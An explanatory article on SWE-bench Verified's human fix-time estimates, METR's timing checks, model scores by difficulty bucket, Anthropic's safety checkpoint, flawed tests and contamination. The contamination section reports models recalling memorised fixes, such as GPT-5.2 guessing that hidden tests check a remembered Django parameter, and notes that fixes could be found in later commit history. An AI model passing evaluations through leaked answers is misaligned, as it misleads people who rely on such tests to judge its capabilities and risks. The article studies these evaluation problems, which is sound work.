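# SWE-bench Verified's Human Fix-Time Estimates and What They Say About AI Coding Ability

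## How OpenAI's annotators estimated the fix times

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 to test how well AI models fix faults in real code. Each task has an estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need to fix it: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, or over 4 hours. These estimates let researchers ask what length of human job an AI model can do, as well as what percentage of problems it solves. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a successor because of contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in models' training data.

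Software developers estimated the fix times by reading each task together with its solution, without timing anyone. How reliable the estimates are depends on exactly what OpenAI asked the developers and what it did with their answers.

### How a task works

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it, both taken from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. An issue is a user's short description of a fault, and a pull request is a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The pull request contains both the fix, called the reference patch or gold patch, and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

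An AI model receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the files to fix the problem. It doesn't see the reference patch or the tests. Grading software then runs two groups of tests on the edited code (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so a pass suggests that the model fixed the problem. The second group passed before and after the human fix, and is used to detect edits that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

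In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half the tasks in the Verified set come from one of the 12 projects, the web framework Django, and that the five largest projects supply over 80%. They also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes.

### Why OpenAI had the tasks checked

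OpenAI was interested in the benchmark because of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track catastrophic risks from its models. One risk category was model autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of that category's Medium level. A benchmark full of impossible tasks would underestimate models' capabilities, which is more dangerous in a safety measurement than overestimating them.

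OpenAI's testing had turned up such tasks. Some had tests so specific that they rejected correct solutions, and others had issue texts too vague to act on. Sometimes the software environment was so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the model did. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" parameter and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the function to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers settled on in the pull request discussion. The issue doesn't mention this warning, so a model would have almost no chance of passing.

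### The annotation campaign

To find the sound tasks in SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python label a random sample of 1,699. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks with particular care and used them to build a test that every annotator had to pass. The annotators were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know each codebase they worked on. Three annotators labelled each task separately.

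Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SPICE*, a paper about automating this kind of labelling, that the annotation campaign took about 2,265 hours. It produced some 5,100 individual annotations, so each took a little under 27 minutes on average. In that time an annotator had to read the issue, the patch and the tests, answer every question and write out reasons, but did not have to attempt the repair.

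The annotators' rubric, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, has three parts. In the first, annotators rate how clear the issue text is on a severity scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means the text makes clear what a successful solution requires, and a 1 means it leaves some blanks but has a sensible reading. A 2 means it is vague enough to leave real doubt about what would count as a solution, and a 3 means the request is almost impossible to understand without more information. The second part uses a similar scale for the tests, from 0 for tests that accept every possible solution to 3 for tests that are too narrow or too broad, or that look for something other than what the issue describes. The rubric includes the scikit-learn task as an example of a 2 on the first scale and a 3 on the second.

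For both scales, OpenAI used the worst of the three annotators' labels. If two annotators thought an issue was clear and the third gave it a 2, OpenAI scored the task as a 2 and removed it.

### The difficulty question

The fix-time estimate comes in the third part, after the questions on which the selection mainly turned. OpenAI asked how long an experienced software engineer, having had a few hours to get familiar with the codebase, would take to understand the problem in the issue, arrive at a solution and write the code for it. The annotator chose one of four ranges and explained the choice. The rubric gives an example for each:

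| Difficulty bucket | Example in the rubric |
| --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding some assertions to a function |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs a bit of thought |
| 1 to 4 hours | Substantially rewriting a function, or editing several files |
| Over 4 hours | A very esoteric issue that needs substantial research and changes more than 100 lines |

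The labels estimate only part of the time a person would spend on an issue. They exclude the few hours the imagined engineer spends getting to know the codebase, so this engineer knows the project better than a newcomer but not as well as a longtime maintainer. The estimates end when the code is written, so they also exclude later review by the maintainers. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, annotators could assume that someone had clarified what the solution must do, leaving the engineer to work out how. This assumption has little effect on the final 500 tasks because the selection removed the ambiguous ones.

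A more serious problem is that the annotators had already seen the solution when they estimated how long the fix would take. The instructions told them to read the pull request before the first question, and the second part had them study the tests alongside the reference patch. Much of the work of fixing a bug is finding it, and a five-line patch gives little indication of how long its author spent searching. Estimates made this way are probably too low. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, reports a few timed human attempts that tend to support this.

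Issues with longer estimated fix times tend to have larger patches. Brand and Denain found that the reference patch changes 5 lines on average in the easiest bucket, 14 in the next and 50 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket, which they count in the estimates' favour. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rubric's examples mention editing several files and changing over 100 lines, which gave annotators a reason to judge by size. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the instructions.

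The question also assumes that the engineer succeeds. OpenAI acknowledged this and wrote that it would expect a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. A label of "1 to 4 hours" is therefore an estimate of how long a successful attempt takes. The annotators did not have to consider how many engineers would give up or submit a fix that fails the hidden tests.

### From three answers to one label

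OpenAI's announcement explains that the worst of the three annotators' ratings was used for severity, but it doesn't explain how their difficulty answers were combined. *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on creating artificial bugs to train AI models, used the released annotations and describes the difficulty rule in an appendix. It reports that each task generally had three difficulty answers, and that the final label was the majority answer, or the median if there was no majority. With three answers on an ordered scale, this rule always gives the median, because any answer shared by two annotators is also the middle one.

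One annotator's severe rating was enough to remove a task, but a single high time estimate didn't raise a task's difficulty rating. If two annotators chose "under 15 minutes" and the third chose "over 4 hours", perhaps after noticing a hidden difficulty, the task went into the easiest bucket. A task needed two votes for the top bucket to be placed there.

There seems to be no published figure for how often the three annotators agreed on difficulty, although OpenAI released the individual annotations and anyone could compute one. Oliva and colleagues calculated agreement on the other two questions but left out difficulty because it played no part in the filtering. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, values below about 0.67 are too low to rely on. They got 0.41 for the tests, and for the clarity of the issue they report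 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. These scores are poor, especially since the calculation merged the four grades into pass or fail. The team also had seven software engineering researchers apply the rubric to 840 other tasks, and their agreement never reached the threshold either.

The difficulty answers may not have been equally scattered. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a companion benchmark of JavaScript tasks with images, reports that three annotators applied OpenAI's difficulty scale to 100 tasks and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, which is substantial agreement. But those annotators were a small group of the paper's own authors, who could more easily share a sense of what counts as an hour's work than OpenAI's 93 contractors could.

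There is also indirect evidence that the labels follow some regular pattern in what the annotators read. The *SWE-smith* team trained a language model to predict the label from the issue text and the reference patch, with the two longest buckets merged. On tasks held back from training, the model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing the most common bucket, and it never confused the shortest bucket with the longest. Neither this result nor a high kappa would show that the times are right, because three people who have all seen the solution can agree closely and still guess too low.

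### How the 500 tasks were chosen

OpenAI discarded every task with a severity of 2 or 3 on either scale, along with any that an annotator had flagged for another major problem. Annotators had marked 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, the filter removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI said it was probably too strict, but accepted this in order to be more confident in the tasks that remained. Some flawed tasks still got through. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading AI systems could solve and judged 14 of them invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in the whole filtered set are flawed.

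From the tasks that passed, OpenAI kept as many as it could with estimates above one hour and filled the remaining places at random. If 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks were filtered out, about 539 passed, so the random draw excluded only about 39 from the final set.

Despite the preference for long tasks, the final set is much easier than the sample it came from. The table combines the full sample's shares from *SWE-bench Multimodal* with the counts from *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models.

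| Difficulty bucket | Share of the 1,699 annotated tasks | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Share of the 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 194 | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 261 | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 42 | 8.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 3 | 0.6% |

About 22% of the sampled tasks had an estimate of over an hour, compared with 9% of the final 500. The filter reduced the number of these long tasks from roughly 377 to 45, so 12% survived, compared with at least 46% of the tasks in the easiest bucket. OpenAI argued that it hadn't simply made the benchmark easier, because AI scores also rose within individual buckets, as they should if the filter was removing impossible tasks. That may well be right, but the filter could still have removed a larger share of the long tasks. A bigger change probably leaves more room for the issue text to omit something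 and for a test to accept only one of several good designs.

The 45 hard tasks that survived the screening are therefore unusual for long tasks, because three outside annotators all found each one clearly described and fairly tested. Brand and Denain say that, across the whole benchmark, the screening also removed loosely scoped issues that an engineer with more context might have solved.

OpenAI and Vals AI published slightly different counts. Both put 45 tasks in the two hardest buckets combined, which cover fixes that take more than one hour. OpenAI put 196 tasks in the easiest bucket, which leaves 259 for the second, while Vals AI has 261 in the second. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Vals AI's counts exactly match the percentages in *SWE-bench Multimodal*.

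## How the estimates compare with timed human work

METR was using OpenAI's fix-time estimates in its own analysis of AI progress, so it checked them directly by timing people on six of the 500 tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports the results in an appendix. Nobody seems to have repeated the check on a larger sample.

### METR's seven timings

METR's timed workers, whom it calls baseliners, are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR drew four of the six tasks at random from the easiest bucket and took the other two from the 1-to-4-hour bucket. The baseliners made seven attempts in total, and METR doesn't say which task was attempted twice.

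| Difficulty bucket | Tasks in the bucket | Tasks timed | Measured times | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 4 | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 0 | None | None |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 2 | All between 2 and 3 hours | 131.6 minutes |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0 | None | None |

The 32.9 minutes is a geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four times), which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. The ordinary average is 46 minutes.

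Three of the four easy tasks took longer than their 15-minute limit, and the slowest took more than five times that limit. The two harder tasks both fell within their estimated ranges. METR concluded that the annotators had underestimated the time needed for the easiest tasks in particular.

METR's table makes the error look larger because it compares the 32.9 minutes with an estimate of 3.9 minutes, a figure no annotator gave. To get a single number for each bucket, METR took the geometric mean of the bucket's two ends, and it treated the lower end of the easiest bucket as 1 minute. With a lower end of 5 minutes, the estimate would be 8.7 minutes and the gap would shrink from eightfold to under fourfold. It is safer to say that most of the sampled tasks took longer than 15 minutes than that the labels are wrong by a factor of eight.

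### How much six tasks can show

Brand and Denain consider METR's sample, about 1% of the benchmark, too small for strong conclusions. It does suggest that tasks in the easiest bucket commonly take longer than the estimated 15 minutes. If only a tenth of them really took contractors that long, a random draw of four would include three or more overruns only about once in 270 tries. The typical size of the overruns is much less certain, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean time on the easy tasks runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours.

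METR found the error only in the easiest bucket, but it tested only one other, the 1-to-4-hour bucket, and timed just two tasks there. That is too few to show that those labels are generally right. The second bucket, which holds over half the benchmark, has no timings.

Most of the tasks also had only one attempt, so a long time could reflect either a hard task or a slow worker. METR also doesn't report scores for the attempts. OpenAI asked how long it would take to reach a solution, so an 8-minute fix that failed the hidden tests would not be a fair comparison.

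Some of the measured time may have nothing to do with the bug. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts at its own tasks and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That is at most about 11 minutes, which could account for the 26-minute attempt but not the 67- and 84-minute ones.

### Maintainers and newcomers

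A better explanation for the long attempts is that the contractors didn't know the code. METR had measured the effect of this unfamiliarity in a separate experiment on one of its own repositories. It collected five recent issues that its staff had needed to fix anyway, and split one in two because it described two unrelated jobs. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, and has contractor times for four of the six tasks. Maintainers graded the contractors' work as they would any pull request, from 0 for a fix that needed a fundamental rework to 1 for one they could merge unchanged.

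| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part (slightly altered) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

METR reports that contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers. The work was often trivial. Issue 11, for example, asked for simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods the codebase relied on, and had to find answers to questions such as METR's example, "what is DVC?"

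The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on every task, though the ratios varied a lot. This held even for issue 8, which took the maintainer four times as long as the others. The pattern looks more like a fixed start-up time than contractors working more slowly throughout. Four tasks are too few to confirm this, and the contractor on issue 8 submitted work that still needed changes, so a finished fix would have taken longer. But a fixed start-up time would explain why the labels failed where they did, because an extra hour pushes a ten-minute fix far outside its bucket and leaves a two-hour fix inside. The start-up time can't always be an hour, since contractors finished two of the easy SWE-bench Verified tasks in 8 and 26 minutes. Some contractors may already have known those projects, which are public and widely used.

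People spend part of their time on a task finding things. In another test, METR took a task in which people search a collection of documents for a fact, replaced the folder and file names with meaningless ones, and stopped telling people which document to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes.

The repository experiment also suggests why OpenAI's annotators might have missed how much time unfamiliarity with the code adds. When METR timed people grading the submitted fixes, contractors took 8 minutes per fix and maintainers took 3.5. Unfamiliarity made judging a finished fix take about twice as long, but it slowed writing one by far more. OpenAI's annotators were mostly judging finished fixes in code they had only recently seen.

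METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the same issues. None of the models completed issue 11 in about 30 runs, although it was among the easiest by maintainer time. Overall, their success rates were roughly what METR would have predicted from the contractors' times, and lower than the maintainers' times implied. This gives some reason to prefer newcomers' times when judging AI, although the models and the contractors struggled for different reasons. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

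### Whose time the labels estimate

METR says in one passage that the labels are meant to represent "high-context maintainer time", but in another it quotes OpenAI's rubric, which allows the engineer only a few hours to get to know the code. Whether the labels are wrong depends on which description is right.

If the labels estimate maintainers' time, the easy ones may be accurate. Dividing 32.9 minutes by METR's slowdown of 5 to 18 times gives 2 to 7 minutes, well under 15. The labels would then apply only to a small group of people, and anyone estimating an ordinary engineer's time would have to raise them. The harder tasks fit this reading less well. At the same ratios, a maintainer would need 7 to 26 minutes for a task that took a contractor 132 minutes, far less than its label of 1 to 4 hours. A fixed startup time of about an hour for contractors fits better, since it would put maintainers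 at around an hour, the low end of the labeled range.

The rubric is the better guide to what the labels mean, because it contains the question the annotators answered. Under the rubric, whether the labels are accurate depends on how well METR's contractors knew the projects, which Brand and Denain note that METR doesn't specify. METR cautions that the labels are probably too low for a person "without context", which suggests that the contractors were new to the projects. If so, they spent some of their time on the familiarisation that OpenAI had told annotators to leave out. A few hours of preparation is long compared with an 84-minute attempt, so it could account for the whole overrun. If the contractors had already had those hours, the labels on three of the four easy tasks are wrong.

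*SWE-bench Multimodal* used the same four time ranges but assumed a developer who had never worked on the codebase or even used it. It put 44% of its 100 annotated tasks above one hour, twice the share in OpenAI's sample of SWE-bench. The tasks also differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the changed definition, but assuming a less familiar developer would raise the estimates.

METR thinks its contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, an average newcomer would take even longer than they did.

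### Whether the buckets rank tasks correctly

The buckets could still rank tasks by difficulty even if the minutes are wrong. All four of METR's tasks labeled easy took less time than both tasks labeled hard, which would happen by chance about one time in 15. But the hard tasks took only four times as long on average, whereas METR's single-number estimates for the two buckets, 3.9 and 120 minutes, differ by a factor of 31. This smaller gap also affects the growth rates that METR calculated from the labels.

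Patch size data covers far more tasks, and it fits the ranking. Brand and Denain found that fixes rise from 5 changed lines in the easiest bucket to 50 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. In *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark that extends the approach to other programming languages, tasks with longer time estimates also have fixes that change more lines and touch more files.

This is weak support, because the annotators had seen the patches and OpenAI's examples encouraged them to judge by size. Length is also a loose guide to time. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI attempts at pull requests from large open-source projects. It reports that the pull requests where the AI passed the tests had taken their original maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Pull requests in the study changed over 500 lines on average, ten times as many as the patches in OpenAI's 1-to-4-hour bucket. The averages for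 time and length may not cover exactly the same pull requests, but the mismatch is large.

AI models' success rates can be used to check the estimates without relying on anyone's impression of the patch. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to AI results on several benchmarks, including 170 tasks for which METR had human times. This method, which comes from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On METR's tasks, the difficulty scores accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. *BRIDGE* then used this relationship to predict a human time for each SWE-bench Verified task from its difficulty score.

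The predicted times rise from each of OpenAI's buckets to the next, which supports the ranking. But they centre on about 4 to 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI's annotators put 61% of the tasks above 15 minutes. A likely explanation is that these tasks are easier for AI models than other work that takes people equally long, because the models have seen these public projects, and perhaps the fixes themselves, in training. A less likely one is that many of the annotators' labels are too high, which is the opposite of what METR's timings suggest. Liu and colleagues' predictions were more accurate on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges with recorded human times, where 92.3% fell between half and twice the recorded time.

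Measures of code complexity and commit history also help predict which tasks AI agents fail. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, computed 151 features for each of 2,594 repair tasks, including the structure of the fix, how many other files depend on the changed code, and how often developers had changed that code before. A model built on these features ranked unseen tasks by how often agents fail them, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But a task that most agents fail can still be quick for a person who knows the code, as issue 11 was for METR's maintainers.

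METR has since collected a larger set of human estimates for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed fixes for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and estimated, on the review form, how long they would take to write a proper pull request from scratch. The write-up doesn't report these estimates, so readers can't use them to check OpenAI's labels against the judgement of people who know the code well. METR used OpenAI's labels for its own analysis of task length. Even if the maintainers' answers were published, they would be estimates rather than recorded times, made with a finished fix on the screen.

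## How AI models scored in each difficulty bucket

OpenAI published the first scores by difficulty bucket in August 2024, when it released the benchmark. Using the same open-source harness, Agentless, its model GPT-4o had solved 16% of SWE-bench but 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published the breakdown to answer a possible objection that it had doubled the score by removing the hard tasks.

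### Why scores rose in 2024

To check whether the screening had only swapped long tasks for short ones, OpenAI ran GPT-4o in several harnesses and averaged the resolve rates within each bucket. If it had, the rates inside each bucket would have stayed the same, as they seemed to for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset deliberately chosen to be easier. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates rose inside the buckets, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold most of the tasks. OpenAI showed the averages in a chart but didn't state them in the text.

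The bucket shares give a rough check that doesn't depend on the chart. The easiest bucket grew from 24.5% of the annotated sample to 38.8% of the final set, a factor of about 1.6, and every other bucket shrank. Even if all the tasks GPT-4o solved had been in the easiest bucket, the new mix alone would have raised its score only from 16% to about 25%. At least 8 points of the increase need another explanation, most obviously the removal of vague issues and unfair tests. But the bucket from 15 minutes to an hour is wide, and the screening may also have favored simpler tasks within it.

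### Scores on one harness

Comparisons over a longer period also need a fixed harness, because switching harnesses can change a score as much as a new model does. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent harness, ten points lower than with Agentless. Vals AI ran nearly all its models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and its scores can be lower than the ones developers publish. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% in the Vals AI run, compared with 80.9% in the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on its own tests of the model.

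The table shows Vals AI's results for seven models, all in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Released | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 83% | 67% | 31% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% | 76.4% |
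| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 87% | 75% | 50% | 33% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between February and September 2026 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Between February and September 2026 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 97.0% |

Scores changed most in the 1-to-4-hour bucket, and the change came late. In February 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved half of the bucket's tasks, and less than four months later Claude Fable 5 solved 93%. That gain barely affects the total score because the bucket has only 42 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 103 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly 60 of them came from the 15-minutes-to-1-hour bucket.

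Annotators estimated that 455 of the 500 tasks would take under an hour. A model that solved all of those and failed every longer task would score 91%, so a high total doesn't guarantee any success on long tasks. No model in Vals AI's table is that lopsided, but models with the same total can differ a good deal on longer tasks. In the 1-to-4-hour bucket, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 32 of the 42 tasks and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 21, though both scored 79.6% overall.

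The scores for tasks over 4 hours are close to meaningless because there are only three such tasks, so each one moves a model's score by 33 points. Mistral Large 3, which solved 41.4% of the full benchmark, solved one of the three, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved none.

Model scores also offer a check on whether the annotators ranked the tasks correctly. Vals AI lists 88 results, and in the lower 77 the resolve rate drops from the first bucket to the second and again to the third. The ranking therefore held for models that failed a fair number of tasks, but it breaks down at the top of the table. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 45 tasks with estimates over an hour, and all 18 of its failures were on tasks that annotators thought an engineer could finish within an hour, so something other than length must be making those 18 tasks hard.

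### Anthropic's safety checkpoint

Anthropic used the 45 longest tasks, the hard subset, as a safety test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for how much AI research a model could do unaided. The lowest threshold, a checkpoint, was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, a stricter security standard and to have worked out in more detail how more capable models could cause harm.

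Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test of "42 valid tasks" with estimates over an hour. Anthropic ran each model ten times and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50%. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, both short of the threshold. Both models passed the other checkpoint test, which asked for an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic judged that test too easy to remain useful, and by September the hard subset was the only checkpoint test left.

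Anthropic doesn't say why it counted 42 tasks as valid rather than 45, but it may have been unable to run the other three. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly left out tasks that failed for technical reasons, and that Anthropic later fixed these problems and used all 500 tasks.

A bigger concern is that these tasks may not represent 2 to 8 hours of work well. All 45 are labeled as taking over an hour, and all but three are in the 1-to-4-hour bucket, so some presumably take less than two hours and very few could take close to eight. OpenAI's annotators estimated times for an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, while Anthropic's checkpoint refers to an entry-level engineer at Anthropic, who would probably be slower. That difference probably brings more of the tasks up to two hours, but few of them near eight. METR's contractors took two to three hours on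 the two tasks from this bucket that they attempted. Bug fixes in 12 Python projects also don't amount to a "wide range" of work.

The checkpoint also required a model to "reliably" complete most such tasks, and an average over ten runs can't show that. A model that always solved the same half of the tasks would get the same average as one that solved every task half the time.

In a safety test, missing a capable model is worse than flagging a model too early. If the tasks are shorter than the work they stand for, a model may pass too early, and Anthropic would take precautions sooner than it had to. A model that fails the shorter tasks is unlikely to manage longer ones, so the test was a reasonable way to rule the ability out. Faulty unit tests can cause the worse error by keeping a capable model below the threshold.

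Later models approached the threshold slowly:

| Model | System card | Average tasks solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 (as a comparison) | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% |
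| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to 45 tasks, which raised the threshold from 21 tasks to 22.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the model missed the threshold by less than one task and that the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower. A single faulty unit test could have decided whether Sonnet 4.6 reached the threshold.

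By then little depended on it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had already met the requirements attached to the checkpoint. The model had saturated most of the automated autonomy tests, and Anthropic would probably discontinue them. Anthropic based its judgement on the next threshold mainly on a survey of its staff. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page about a later Anthropic model, reports that a new version of the policy that month put less weight on pass-or-fail levels and more on general risk reports.

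Stronger models would have passed easily. In Vals AI's mini-SWE-agent results, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 33 of the 45 tasks.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Six days after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

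OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), although three annotators had approved each one in 2024.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require an implementation detail that a correct fix doesn't need. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, involves making a program read type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. For example, a task from sympy, a mathematics library, came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The model is given only one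 of them, but the tests cover all three. The last seven tasks had other faults.

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025. They got about 6% by applying the 35% rate of invalid tasks in their sample to all the tasks that five leading systems had failed, and 10% by extending it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved. OpenAI looked at more tasks, with more reviewers for each, and found a higher rate of faults. By its own standard, 16.4% is a minimum, since it didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Those probably contain far fewer faults, though, because o3 solved them consistently.

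Both estimates are hard to reconcile with the scores that followed. OpenAI said the faults made a task extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, but 17 results in Vals AI's table are higher. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Even if only 5% of the tasks are flawed, it solved at least 10 of those 25.

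Some of these tasks are probably less unfair than the reviewers thought. Brand and Denain say they deliberately judged strictly. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions only negative hours while its tests also cover negative minutes, though a careful programmer might well handle both. A model seems much less likely to guess the name `get_annotation` unless it had seen the fix before.

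### Contamination

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote from memory that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1, and guessed that hidden tests would check for it.

OpenAI then tested for memorisation more widely. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out memorised details. A separate model judged how much they revealed and whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task when given only the task's ID.

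This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks and their fixes. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, and a model that can recite a patch under determined questioning may not use that memory when it works on the task normally.

Keeping benchmark answers out of training data is difficult. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says its filters include one that removes documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlap with a benchmark, and that some benchmark material got through anyway. Such a filter would probably miss the main source of SWE-bench Verified answers, which is the current code of Django and the other projects. That code includes the accepted fixes but doesn't look like a benchmark.

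A model that doesn't remember the human fix could still look it up in the project's later version history. Epoch AI deletes this history before each run. Vals AI's description of its method doesn't mention this step.

Anthropic has argued that memorisation doesn't explain its models' gains. Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, scored 93.9%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in the model's system card, Anthropic filtered out problems that showed signs of memorisation, using thresholds from lenient to strict, and the improvement remained at every threshold.

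The argument works well against the claim that the newer model had simply memorized more patches. It is weaker for cases like `edit_only`, where a model uses a remembered fact but writes its own code, because a filter could easily miss them. It also covers only the improvement from one model to the next, so it doesn't rule out an advantage that both models may have had from knowing these projects.

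Results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the improvement was real. According to the *SWE-bench* page in the same set of notes, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 53.4% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 77.8%. That is a bigger gain than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI ran its contamination test on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could produce a complete reference patch.

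### What near-perfect scores mean

Brand and Denain had earlier written that saturating the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That still seems right for well-known public projects with clearly written issues. The rise from 40% to 90% in the 1-to-4-hour bucket is too large, and too well matched by gains elsewhere, to come mostly from memorization. It is less clear that a model would solve 90% of tasks with the same time estimates in private code it had never seen. If a model remembers even part of a fix, the time an engineer would need to find that fix no longer measures the work the model did.

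A patch can pass the tests and still introduce a bug they don't cover, and METR found that maintainers would have rejected many of the passing patches they reviewed.

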